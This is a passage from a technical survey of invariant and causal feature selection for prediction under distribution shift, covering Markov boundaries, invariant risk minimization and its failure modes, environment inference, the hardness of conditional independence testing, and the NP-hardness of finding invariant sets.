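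With unlimited data and reliable tests, the method accepts only sets that separate the label from T, so the best predictor based on an accepted set is the same in the source and target environments. Magliacane and colleagues add that its mean squared error is also the same, but this requires a further condition. For example, if severity varied more at high doses and the new ward had more high-dose patients, the error would be larger there, even though the distribution of severity given dose had not changed. The method also has no finite-sample bound like ICP's.

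The simulations used 200 random linear models, each with three variables, including the label, and two interventions. The method gave an answer for 121 of them. With 1,000 observations per environment and large shifts, it predicted better than a random forest that chose features by source error alone. With very small shifts it predicted worse, because it discarded useful features even though the shifts would have added little error.

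The method showed no advantage on real data. The team built 1,000 small prediction tasks from blood measurements of 441 ordinary mice and about 10 mice for each of 13 switched-off genes. The method abstained in 170 tasks and did about as well as the random forest in the rest. With only about ten mice per gene, the independence tests had little data. Computation also limits the method, since the implementation could handle only about seven variables on a laptop.

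### Searching for the Markov boundary in several datasets

One way to handle more features is to look only at those near the label. Yu, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Source Causal Feature Selection*, assume that each dataset comes from an experiment that may have fixed the values of some features but never of the label. They seek the most predictive invariant set, S*, and give bounds on it:

PA(Y) ⊆ S* ⊆ MB(Y)

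where PA(Y) is the set of parents and MB(Y) the Markov boundary. Like the stable blanket, S* equals the whole boundary if no experiment manipulates a child of the label, and only the parents if the experiments manipulate every child. The bounds do not apply to every invariant set. Yu and colleagues state that the parents are the smallest one, but on the earlier wards with identical masks, exposure alone was invariant and did not include dose, the only parent.

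The upper bound limits the search, but one dataset may not be enough to find the whole Markov boundary. If an experiment holds temperature fixed, temperature no longer responds to the illness, so it is not in the boundary for that dataset. Yu and colleagues prove that if each feature is unmanipulated in at least one dataset, the union of the boundaries across datasets is the full Markov boundary. Otherwise, the union contains at least all the parents.

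Their algorithm, MCFS, finds a boundary in each dataset with a standard method, takes the union of the boundaries, and checks every subset of the union for stability. The check is crude because it compares the average mutual information between the label and each individual feature in the subset, rather than the distribution of the label given the whole subset. Mutual information measures how strongly two variables are associated and is zero if they are independent. In the cause-and-symptom model, the mutual information between X1 and Y is 0.35 in environment A and 0.80 in B, although Y given X1 has the same distribution in both. MCFS could therefore reject a true cause just because the cause's own distribution had widened.

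The last step of MCFS selects the candidate with the highest accuracy on the labelled test data. Its reported accuracy is therefore too high an estimate of its accuracy in a new environment, and comparisons with methods that did not use those labels are unfair.

Yu and colleagues also compared the true parents with the true boundary, which avoids both problems. They simulated data from a 37-variable model of a patient-monitoring system, with heart rate as the label, and intervened on features in its boundary. With five training sets of 500 cases, classifiers that used only heart rate's single parent were 90% to 91% accurate on a test set with different interventions, compared with 79% to 81% for classifiers that used all eight features in the boundary.

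### Do estimated boundaries improve prediction?

Even without any shift, a smaller feature set might predict better because the model has less to learn. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, tested this on 3,450 simulated tasks with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 observations each. The training and test data followed the same distribution. Using the true Markov boundary instead of all the features reduced the median prediction error by:

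- 35% for ridge regression, a linear method that keeps every feature but shrinks the coefficients
- 24% for a neural network
- 18% for TabICL and 12% for TabPFN, two networks pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables
- 4% for XGBoost, which combines decision trees
- 2% for LASSO

The methods that gained least already do much of the feature selection. LASSO drops many features, and a decision tree ignores those it does not split on. The gains were largest when there were many features and few of them were in the boundary.

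In practice, one has to estimate the boundary. Wan and colleagues tried GES and two algorithms that search only around the label, Grow-Shrink and HITON-MB. The table gives precision (the share of selected features that belong to the boundary), recall (the share of the boundary that the algorithm found), and how often the selected features predicted better than all the features:

| Features | Algorithm | Precision | Recall | Better with ridge | Better with TabPFN | Better with XGBoost |
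|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | GES | 0.83 | 0.33 | 7% | 1% | 14% |
| 40 | Grow-Shrink | 0.84 | 0.69 | 49% | 21% | 49% |
| 40 | HITON-MB | 0.76 | 0.43 | 11% | 5% | 25% |
| 200 | Grow-Shrink | 0.57 | 0.75 | 99% | 37% | 78% |
| 200 | HITON-MB | 0.82 | 0.49 | 58% | 1% | 56% |

Models usually predicted worse with an estimated boundary than with the full feature set. The clear exceptions were ridge regression and XGBoost at 200 features, especially with Grow-Shrink. TabPFN did better with all the features in most tasks throughout. GES finished only 9% of its runs with 80 features and none with 100. The other two algorithms went no higher than 200 features, but the gain from knowing the true boundary was largest above that number.

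The main reason for the poor results is that the algorithms tended to miss features, and a missed feature usually costs more than an extra one. For a linear model with normal variables, fitted by ordinary regression to n observations, Wan and colleagues show that any p features that include the whole boundary give an expected squared error of

σ² + σ²·p/(n − p − 1)

where σ² is the smallest error that any predictor could achieve. An extra feature therefore costs roughly σ²/n, which vanishes as data accumulate. A missing boundary feature takes information with it, and more data cannot restore it.

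In the earlier ward model with six features, predicting from the Markov boundary gives an error of 0.33. Leaving out arthritis raises the error to 0.4, no matter how many patients there are. With 1,000 patients, adding one irrelevant feature raises it by only about 0.0003, so about 165 irrelevant features would do as much harm as leaving out arthritis. With limited data, independence tests often fail to detect a weak dependence, so the algorithm tends to make the more harmful mistake of dropping a relevant feature.

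This comparison changes when the distribution shifts. If the effect of severity on temperature reverses, as in the earlier comparison of wards, keeping temperature adds far more prediction error than leaving it out, and more data from the old ward would not reduce that error.

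## Learned representations and missing environment labels

All the methods so far select columns from a table, which works only if each cause has its own column. Photographs and text don't meet this condition. A given pixel shows part of a cow in one picture and grass in the next, so no fixed subset of pixels represents the animal's shape. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation happens between the real-world things the camera captured, not between pixels.

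A subset search can fail with as few as two columns if each mixes a cause with an effect. In the cause-and-symptom model, the dose of virus (X1) affects severity (Y), which affects temperature (X2). Suppose the data contain only the sum X1 + X2 and the difference X1 − X2. Between environments A and B, the best slope for predicting Y from the sum changes from 0.50 to 0.63, and the best slope from the difference changes from −0.50 to 0.67. The two columns together carry the same information as X1 and X2, which is not an invariant set, and the empty set is not invariant either. So no subset passes, even though the average of the two columns is X1. To recover X1, a method must be able to build new features from the columns.

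### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into new features, and a predictor w that uses them. Write R_e for the average error in environment e. The objective is to

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best predictor from Φ in every training environment

With squared error, the constraint means the average label given Φ(X) is the same in every environment, wherever the values of Φ(X) overlap. Arjovsky and colleagues require only a stable average to allow the noise in the label to vary across environments, in which case ICP's test on the residuals would reject even the true parents.

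This problem is hard to solve, because every candidate Φ requires finding the best predictor in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself and multiplies it by a number w fixed at 1:

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ·(the derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero if no rescaling of the predictions would lower the error in that environment. With squared error, this means

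E[(Y − Φ(X))·Φ(X)] = 0 in environment e

and λ sets how heavily violations count. A more obvious penalty would be the distance between w and each environment's own best weights. Arjovsky and colleagues show that it jumps at exactly the solution they want. If Φ shrinks the symptom almost to zero, regression compensates with an enormous weight.

They also prove a theorem for linear models. The label depends linearly on hidden stable variables, and the d observed columns are linear mixtures of these and unstable ones. Let r be the rank of Φ, meaning the number of independent combinations it keeps. If one predictor is optimal on Φ in more than

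d − r + d/r

training environments, and these environments differ enough from one another, then it is optimal on Φ in every environment the model allows. For two columns and r = 1, this requires four environments. For 1,000 columns and r = 100, it requires 911. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a nonlinear version, but they found that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

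### Coloured MNIST

The best-known of those experiments used Coloured MNIST, which is made from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, with 25% of the labels flipped at random. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured each image red or green so that the colour did not match the label for 10% of images in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The digit's shape therefore predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every environment, while colour is 85% accurate on average in training and 10% accurate in the test.

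| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

In 2019 this was encouraging evidence that IRM could work with neural networks. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues had picked IRM's settings by its accuracy in all three environments, including the test environment. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings at random instead, IRM still had a clearly lower test error than ordinary training. But choosing among those IRM runs by their training results would have given a model that did worse in the test environment than a constant prediction.

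### Stable averages can mislead

Comparing only averages can let a symptom pass by coincidence, as in the earlier example of two wards with v = 1 and b = 1 or 0.5, where the best prediction from temperature alone is (2/3)·X2 on both. To see what IRM would do there, take any predictor w1·X1 + w2·X2. Its penalty is zero if

w1² + 2·w1·w2 + 3·w2² = w1 + 2·w2 (for b = 1)

w1² + w1·w2 + 1.5·w2² = w1 + w2 (for b = 0.5)

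Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w2·(w1 + 1.5·w2 − 1) = 0. If w2 = 0, then w1 is 0 or 1. Otherwise w1 = 1 − 1.5·w2, and substituting this gives w2 = 2/3 and w1 = 0. The only non-zero predictors that pass are therefore X1 and (2/3)·X2. Both have an average training error of 1.0, so IRM's objective does not favor the cause. On a ward where b = −1, their errors are 1 and 6, respectively.

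A test of the whole distribution would reject X2 because its errors are larger on the ward with b = 0.5. Data from a third ward with v = 1 and any other value of b would also show that X2 is not invariant. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* excludes such cases by assuming that spurious features never exactly make up for missing invariant ones.

In the original environments A and B, a search over subsets would find only X1, even if it compared only averages. But IRM can also combine columns, and three non-zero linear predictors pass:

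| Predictor | Error in A | Error in B | Error at v = 1, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.92·X1 + 0.19·X2 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.52 |
| −0.28·X1 + 0.68·X2 | 0.92 | 4.41 | 7.09 |

IRM would choose the second because it has the lowest training error. It still does better than pooling the data, which gave an error of 2.73 in the new environment, but it is not invariant. The penalty does not cause this failure, because the combination also satisfies IRM's original constraint. All the variables are normal, so the average severity given this combination is the same in A and B. Adding a third ward with v = 1 and b = 0.5 would leave only X1.

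### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs in a simple classification model. The label is +1 or −1, and each hidden feature is normally distributed with a mean that changes sign with the label. The means of the stable features are the same in every environment, while those of the d_e unstable features vary. When the input is a linear mixture of these features, and barring degenerate cases, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the stable features if and only if it has more than d_e training environments.

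To see why, suppose pictures of cows and camels have two unstable features, greenness and brightness, each with noise of variance 1. Cows average 2 for greenness and 1 for brightness in one country, and 1 and 2 in another. Camels average the negatives of these values. The sum of the two features averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries, so IRM's constraint allows a classifier that uses the sum.

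A stable measure of shape that averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with variance 1, would be 84% accurate. The sum of greenness and brightness alone is 98% accurate, and adding shape raises this to 99%, so IRM would use both shape and the sum. In a country where greenness and brightness have the opposite signs, the combined predictor would be 7% accurate. A third training country where cows average 1 for both greenness and brightness would show that the sum is unstable. In general, each environment imposes one equation on the weights of the unstable features, and a misleading combination exists when there are at least as many weights as equations.

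*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) similarly requires that some difference between environments expose every spurious direction. It adds that fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features vary in a limited or structured way. *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) studies hidden factors in a model without noise. The stable factors can be recovered if no unstable direction is common to all the environments, though only up to an invertible transformation. That is enough for prediction because a predictor can adapt to the transformation. Finding which factors also have a stable relation to a label requires a further condition on the labels.

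For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result by constructing a predictor that uses only stable features near the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as d_e grows, so IRM can hardly distinguish it from a predictor that uses only stable features everywhere. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it predicts almost exactly as the ordinary model would, and if the unstable correlations reverse, it can be wrong almost every time. The theorem doesn't show that training would find this predictor, but the IRM objective doesn't rule it out, as any guarantee for nonlinear IRM would have to.

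### Errors that cancel in the penalty

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which is specific to the practical version. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two yes-or-no features, shape and colour. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time. Colour disagrees 20% and 25% of the time in training and 90% in the test. With unlimited data, half the mean squared error is:

| Method | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 25% | Colour wrong 90% |
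|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version does worse than ordinary training because it checks only one average per environment. With labels of +1 and −1, it predicts 0.96 when shape and colour both indicate +1, which is above the true averages of 0.95 and 0.93 in the two environments. When shape indicates +1 but colour indicates −1, it predicts 0.29, which is below the true averages of 0.38 and 0.50. These errors cancel in the penalty. Kamath and colleagues show that the method still selects this predictor however many environments one adds in which colour is wrong less than 28% of the time.

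The result was milder with neural networks and real images, where IRM did about as well as ordinary training. The runs that best minimized each method's objective predicted no better than a constant.

Even the original constraint can lead to a poor choice when several invariant predictors exist. In an example from Kamath and colleagues with two such predictors, the one with the smaller training error has a slightly larger worst-case error (0.50 against 0.47). Both versions of the constraint are also fragile in finite samples, because random variation can leave no predictor that satisfies the constraint exactly. In one example, after the training frequencies changed by at most half a percentage point, only the constant prediction satisfied the practical constraint. The penalized form tolerates small violations, but its result depends on λ, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way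 to choose it.

### Repairs

IRM also fails when the stable features determine the label completely, as when people label photographs of cows and camels by the animal's shape. Let S be 1 for a cow's shape and 0 for a camel's, and let P be 1 for pasture and 0 for desert. The rule "cow if S + 0.5·P is above 0.75" makes no mistakes on any combination of these values. If we count only mistakes, the rule is optimal in every training environment, and adding more such environments doesn't reveal that it uses the background. But if a new kind of background had P = −1, the rule would misclassify a cow as a camel.

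*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* deals with this by choosing the predictor whose output carries the least information among those that are equally good. Using P as well as S adds information without improving accuracy, so the method drops P. In practice, it penalizes the variance of the output. The paper proves that this works in linear classification if the stable features in the new environment stay within the range seen in training. It also proves that no algorithm can guarantee success if those features can leave that range and the training data have a gap between the classes.

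Its experiments support the bottleneck more clearly than its combination with IRM. On a synthetic task of this kind with three environments, ordinary training had an error of 42% and IRM 45%. Adding the bottleneck to either reduced the error to zero. With six environments, the error with the bottleneck was 2% for ordinary training but 43% for IRM. On a task where the stable features did not determine the label, every method performed close to chance with three environments. With six environments, IRM did best without the bottleneck.

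*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of environments needed in Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model. Within a class, only unstable features can make the averages differ between two environments, so one can use these differences to find the unstable directions and remove them. This still takes one more environment than there are unstable features. With fewer, the method can miss unstable directions. In the example above, the averages for greenness and brightness reveal that their difference is unstable, but not that their sum is.

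Two environments are enough, however, if we compare how much the features vary within a class. The stable features contribute equally to the covariance matrix in each environment, so subtracting one matrix from the other cancels their contribution and leaves every unstable direction. The method assumes that the noise in all the unstable features changes together. For real images and text, Wang and colleagues apply it to the features of an already trained network. This consistently improved accuracy on the group where accuracy was lowest, though the theorem does not cover such features.

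Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, strengthen the test itself. For a predictor g, they add a penalty proportional to

Σ_e max_f E_e[(Y − g(X))·f(X) − f(X)²/2]

where f can be any function of the features that g uses. The maximum is half the mean squared difference between g and the best predictor from those features in environment e. The practical version of IRM, by contrast, checks the error only against the prediction itself.

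This would reject 0.92·X1 + 0.19·X2 in environments A and B, because the error is uncorrelated with the prediction but still correlated with X1 and X2 separately. It would not reject (2/3)·X2 in the other example, because (2/3)·X2 is the best prediction from X2 on both wards. Gu and colleagues exclude such coincidences with a condition on how the environments differ, and prove that two environments can then be enough, even with nonlinear relations. But their method selects among existing columns, so it does not solve the problem with pixels.

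### Why environment labels matter

All of this assumes that we know which environment each case came from. Many datasets are mixtures without such labels, and several methods try to infer the environments from the features and the label. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe two ways of generating the same data, which in terms of Coloured MNIST are:

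| Stable feature | Environment | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Shape | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Colour | 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Colour | 2 | 70% | 85% |

If we pool the two environments in equal parts, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, whichever feature is stable. The full joint distribution of shape, colour and label is also the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell from the pooled data which feature to keep, however many images it has. Lin and colleagues prove that a similar alternative exists for pooled data in general.

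They then built the second dataset, in which colour is the stable feature, and tested a method called EIIL on both. EIIL trains an ordinary model and uses its predictions to divide the data into groups, assuming that the model has mostly learned the spurious feature. Its test accuracy was 67.2% when shape was stable but only 17.8% when colour was. IRM with the true environment labels reached 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively. EIIL therefore succeeded on the original dataset because its assumption happened to hold there.

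### Information that can replace the labels

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses extra information about each case, such as when or where someone collected it. It searches for the division of the data by this information that makes the current predictor look least stable, and trains the predictor to withstand that division. To identify the stable features, the extra information must meet two conditions:

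- Once the stable features are known, it says nothing more about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on it changes that feature's relation to the label.

The first condition rules out direct causes and effects of the label, so one still needs some causal knowledge. In a test on satellite data, models learned to classify land cover outside Africa and were then tested in Africa. Ordinary training reached 58.3% accuracy, while ZIN reached 62.5% using climate and 66.1% using location. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with climate to the information it contains about land cover itself.

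They also trained models to detect smiles in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% for ordinary training, 67.3% for ZIN with seven annotations such as age and glasses, and 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones. Smiling raises the cheeks, so this annotation probably violates the first condition, and ZIN's gain over ordinary training does not clearly support the theory.

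Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, propose TIVA, a method that automatically looks for features that are independent of the label and uses them to divide the data. Under faithfulness, such a feature cannot be a descendant of the label, so it adds no information about the label once the label's parents are known.

In the six-feature ward model, time of day is such a feature. It is independent of severity but affects temperature. A temperature of 38 °C indicates a sicker patient in the morning than in the evening, when body temperature is normally higher. Dividing patients by time of day therefore shows that temperature is unstable, while dose remains stable. But if the predictor can also use time of day, it can correct for the difference, and the instability disappears. Tan and colleagues' theorem assumes that no added feature can remove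 the instability, so it seems to require excluding the features that define the division from the predictor.

The division can also make a useful feature look unstable. Arthritis raises the blood marker and is independent of severity, so the marker's relation to severity differs between patients with and without arthritis, even though it is the same on every ward.

Dividing the data by an ordinary model's mistakes can fail to expose spurious features. As mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues showed that groups with different proportions of each label force a stable predictor to use spurious features. They also require that every predictive function of the spurious features be unstable across the groups. Suppose there are two spurious features, pasture and sunshine, which are independent among cows and among camels, and the model relies mostly on pasture. Dividing the pictures by whether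 pasture predicts the label correctly doesn't change how common sunshine is among cows or among camels. If both groups also have the same proportion of cows, sunshine predicts the label equally well in each, so it passes as stable.

Chen and colleagues instead form groups within which the model's spurious prediction is independent of the label, and reweight the cases to balance the labels. This method consistently outperformed EIIL on images and text. Their guarantee requires the first model to capture the spurious correlations perfectly, and the pooled data cannot confirm that it does.

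*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) argues that its invariance penalty does nothing unless the features can predict the environment. It therefore checks that some feature shares at least 0.05 nats of information with the constructed environments (a nat is about 1.44 bits). All of its environments passed, with 0.396 to 0.626 nats. IRM doesn't require this in general, because in Coloured MNIST neither shape nor colour alone reveals the environment, yet the correlation between colour and label differs between environments. Passing the check also doesn't guarantee good environments, since a division based on an effect of the label could pass and still make the true causes look unstable.

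## Limits set by sample size and computing time

With finite data, a set of features passes an invariance test whenever the test fails to detect a difference between environments, so small samples let spurious features through. Suppose two wards treat fever slightly differently, so that in the cause-and-symptom model the effect of severity on temperature is b = 1 on one ward and b = 0.9 on the other, with v = 1 on both. Dose and temperature together are then not an invariant set, because the variance of severity given both is 0.50 on the first ward and 0.55 on the second. With 100 patients per ward, a 5% test comparing these variances would miss the difference about 92% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,000 patients per ward. If the pair passes, a search for the most accurate set will choose it, and on a new ward with b = −1 its error will be about 3.4, compared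 with 1 for dose alone.

The opposite mistake is to reject the true parents. The error bound of invariant causal prediction (ICP) assumes that the test does this with probability at most α. If the test rejects them more often, the features common to all the sets it does not reject may include false causes. In simulations by Patel with 1,000 features and a sample size of 1,000, these common features included an average of 0.38 false causes per run, whereas perfect tests would have given none.

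### No test suits every distribution

One would like a test that keeps its promised error rate whatever the data look like. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove the limit mentioned earlier, that such a test is useless if the features are continuous. Take any sample size and any α. If a test rejects with probability at most α for every distribution in which

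Y is independent of E given X_S

then it also rejects with probability at most α for every distribution in which this is false. A test that ignored the data and rejected 5% of the time at random would do as well.

The reason is similar to the earlier problem of the X-ray mark that identifies the hospital. A continuous feature can contain such a mark in its distant decimal places, where no finite sample is enough to detect a pattern. So for any real difference between two wards, one can construct distributions that produce very similar data but in which the dose identifies the ward. In these distributions, the dose is technically an invariant set. A test cannot check for every hidden pattern, so to avoid rejecting these distributions too often, it must also fail to detect the real difference.

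More data do not solve the problem. If a test eventually detects even one real difference with probability above 5%, then at arbitrarily large sample sizes there are still invariant sets that it rejects more than 5% of the time. Ordinary independence is easier to test, because one can shuffle the environment labels among all patients and see how large a difference chance produces. Testing independence given the dose would require shuffling only among patients with exactly the same dose, but when the dose is continuous, no two patients have the same one. If a feature takes only a few values, such as smoker and non-smoker, the difficulty disappears because one can test each group separately.

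Any useful test must therefore assume something about the distributions. Shah and Peters propose one, the generalised covariance measure, whose assumptions are fairly easy to judge. To test whether S is invariant, it predicts the label and the environment from the features in S and checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. If S is invariant, patients from an unexpected ward should be no sicker on average than predicted. The test is valid in large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors, measured against the true averages, shrinks faster than 1/n. It checks only for differences in the average label, so a symptom can still pass by coincidence.

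### Tests that reject the true parents

Patel compared five tests on simulated data with ten features, five environments and a sample size of 2,000. The label's response to its parents followed a straight line, a rising curve, or a curve that levels off. Each test had a nominal false rejection rate of 5%. Since nothing intervened on the label, every rejection of the true parents was a mistake.

| Test | Parents rejected, linear | Parents rejected, rising curve | Parents rejected, levelling off | Sets missing a parent rejected | Parents plus an effect rejected |
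|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups patients by predicted label | 49.3% | 50.0% | 24.0% | 98% | 81% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 100% | 100% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Flexible regression, no groups | 6.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 100% | 86% |
| Flexible regression, groups by features | 6.7% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 100% | 28% |
| The same, with a further correction within groups | 4.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 100% | 16% |

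The first test fits one regression to all the data, groups patients with similar predictions, and compares the regression's errors between environments within each group. But patients in the same group can have very different features. If one environment has more of one kind of patient, and the regression is slightly wrong about that kind, the errors differ between environments and the test wrongly detects a change in the label's mechanism.

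The generalised covariance measure relies on a regression that predicts the environment from the features. When interventions shift the features strongly, the features almost determine the environment, and the regression becomes unreliable. Patel attributes the test's false rejections to this lack of overlap between environments. But weakening the regression's regularization reduced the false rejection rate from 100% to 13.3%, which is still too high, so the original setting seems to have caused much of the problem.

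Patel adopted the fourth test, which groups patients by their features and shuffles environment labels within each group. It rejects the parents only slightly too often, but when a set contains both the parents and an effect of the label, it fails to reject the set 72% of the time. This does little harm if the search starts with small sets and stops at the first that passes, but it is a serious problem if the search picks the most accurate passing set, because including an effect of the label usually improves accuracy in training.

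Environments must differ for an invariance test to rule anything out. But if they differ too much, few patients in one environment resemble patients in another, leaving little to compare. Better tests can only partly solve this problem.

### How far from invariant a set must be

Even a well-calibrated test can find the parents only if the wrong sets are wrong by a detectable amount. Patel measures how far a set S is from invariance by

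D(S) = Σ_e ‖C_e − C̄‖²

where C_e represents the distribution of the label given S in environment e, and C̄ is the average of these over environments. D(S) is zero exactly when S is invariant. The margin condition requires D(S) ≥ γ for every candidate set that is not invariant, for some γ above zero.

Suppose there are m environments and every C_e is estimated to within ε. The estimated distance between C_e and the average is then off by at most 2ε. An invariant set therefore has an estimated D of at most 4mε², so the procedure accepts every set up to that threshold. A set that is not invariant has at least one environment whose true distance from the average is √(γ/m) or more, and whose estimated distance is at least √(γ/m) − 2ε. This is enough for rejection if

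γ > 4m·(1 + √m)²·ε²

With five environments, the margin γ must exceed about 209ε². The error ε shrinks with the sample size n like n^(−b), where b is at most ½ and usually smaller, so the required sample size grows like (1/γ)^(1/(2b)). Halving γ doubles the required sample size if b = ½ and quadruples it if b = ¼. The theorem also assumes Patel's two activation conditions.

Patel's simulations with 1,000 features and four parents show what happens below the margin. Screening first reduced the features to ten. At a sample size of 500, when these were tested one at a time, the test accepted an average of 0.8 features out of ten. None could be invariant alone, since the label had four parents, but a search for the smallest passing set would often stop at one of them. At a sample size of 2,000, the test accepted no single features, but the search found exactly the right parents in only three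 of eight runs.

### The number of subsets

With p features there are 2^p subsets, so 10 features give 1,024 and 20 give about a million. With 40 features, a computer running a thousand tests a second would need about 35 years to test every subset. Searching only small sets helps, but 1,000 features still form about 41 billion sets of four.

The usual remedy is to screen the features first, keeping the ones that best predict the label in the pooled data. Reducing 1,000 features to ten leaves 385 non-empty sets of at most four. But if screening drops a parent of the label, the later search cannot recover it, and ICP's proof no longer applies because the true set of parents is not among the sets tested. Screening can keep strong effects of the label instead of weak causes. It can also drop a parent whose effects cancel, like the outside temperature in the heated house, because such a parent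 may show no association with the label.

In Patel's simulations, screening to ten features kept 56% of the parents at a sample size of 250 and 84% at 2,000. Another experiment varied the number of features kept (overlap is again intersection divided by union):

| Features kept | Sets to test | Parents kept | Overlap of smallest passing set with parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 56 | 46% | 0.03 |
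| 10 | 385 | 83% | 0.47 |
| 14 | 1,470 | 96% | 0.59 |

Keeping more features gives the test more chances to accept a wrong set, but in these runs the benefit of losing fewer parents outweighed that risk.

Screening without an invariance test did surprisingly well. At a sample size of 2,000, its four top-ranked features had an overlap of 0.62 with the parents, compared with 0.50 for the smallest passing set and 0.41 for the features common to all passing sets. But screening reported an average of one false cause per run, while the common features included none. The invariance test therefore made the answer more cautious but not more complete.

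### Finding an invariant set is NP-hard

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that even a cleverer algorithm is very unlikely to avoid the exhaustive search in general. They consider two environments with linear relations and give the algorithm the exact covariances, as if it had unlimited data. The algorithm must decide whether any set of features has a nonzero best linear predictor that is the same in both environments.

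This problem is provably NP-hard. An algorithm that always solved it in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of p, would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a search for an invariant set. The puzzle is a list of k clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means setting each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. The three variables in a clause have eight combinations of values, and seven of them make the clause true. Gu and colleagues create one feature for each of these seven combinations in each clause, plus one extra feature, for a total of p = 7k + 1 features.

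In the first environment, the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and each has covariance 1 with the label. The best predictor from any set of features therefore gives each feature in the set a weight of 1. The set is invariant only if the best predictor in the second environment also gives each of them a weight of 1.

In the second environment, two of the combination features have covariance 1 if they conflict, either because they are different combinations for the same clause or because they give a shared variable opposite values. Otherwise their covariance is 0. The extra feature has covariance ½ with each of the others, and every feature has variance 5p. Regression weights of 1 require each chosen feature's covariance with the label to equal the sum of its covariances with all the chosen features, including itself. Gu and colleagues set the covariances with the label so that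 this gives

5p + (number of conflicts) + ½·(1 if the extra feature is chosen, otherwise 0) = 5p + ½

for each chosen combination feature, and

5p + ½·(number of combination features chosen) = 5p + k/2

for the extra feature. The first equation forces the extra feature into the set and rules out conflicts. The second requires exactly k combination features. Since two combinations for one clause conflict, there must be exactly one per clause, and together they assign every variable a consistent value. An invariant set therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and finding the set reveals the solution.

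Because each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one invariant set, Gu and colleagues can show that the problem remains hard even when there is at most one such set, so the difficulty does not come from choosing among many. It also remains hard when each feature is correlated with only a few others, when all the wrong sets are clearly wrong, and when an approximate answer is enough. The last result is unusual, because in ordinary sparse regression, finding the best small set of features is also hard, but fast methods such as LASSO still predict reasonably well.

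The theorem concerns the worst case, in which the covariances encode a 3SAT logic problem, a structure not expected in hospital records. Even though 3SAT is NP-hard, programs routinely solve very large logic problems that arise in practice. The hard examples also have large invariant sets, containing about a seventh of all the features. If the set has at most four of the p features, an exhaustive search takes time roughly proportional to p⁴, which is polynomial but slow for large p.

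Extra assumptions can make the problem easy. Gu and colleagues show that if the features in the invariant set are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, one can examine each feature separately and discard those whose regression slope changes. This takes p checks instead of 2^p, and they build a penalized regression on a more general version of the idea. But real causes are often correlated, as age and blood pressure are. The theorem is no reason to give up on a particular dataset, since the dataset may satisfy assumptions that make the problem easier. However, any fast method guaranteed to find invariant sets must rely on some further assumption, and it helps to ask what that assumption is.

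### Letting a few new labels decide

If a few labelled cases from the new environment are available, there is no need to settle on one set beforehand. Kostin and colleagues fit a linear predictor for each candidate set on plentiful data from the old environments, called the source, and use n labelled cases from the new one, the target, to choose among them. The candidates could be all the sets that pass a test of invariance. The procedure has two stages:

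1. Fit an ordinary regression with all p features to half of the target cases. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from it by more than chance would explain. If none are left, use this regression.
2. On the other half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that favours the more accurate ones. Discard those whose predictions are far from the average, and repeat until nothing changes.

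Because of the first stage, the result is never much worse than learning from the target cases alone, even if every candidate on the list is bad. Learning from the target cases alone gives an error of order p/n above that of the best linear predictor.

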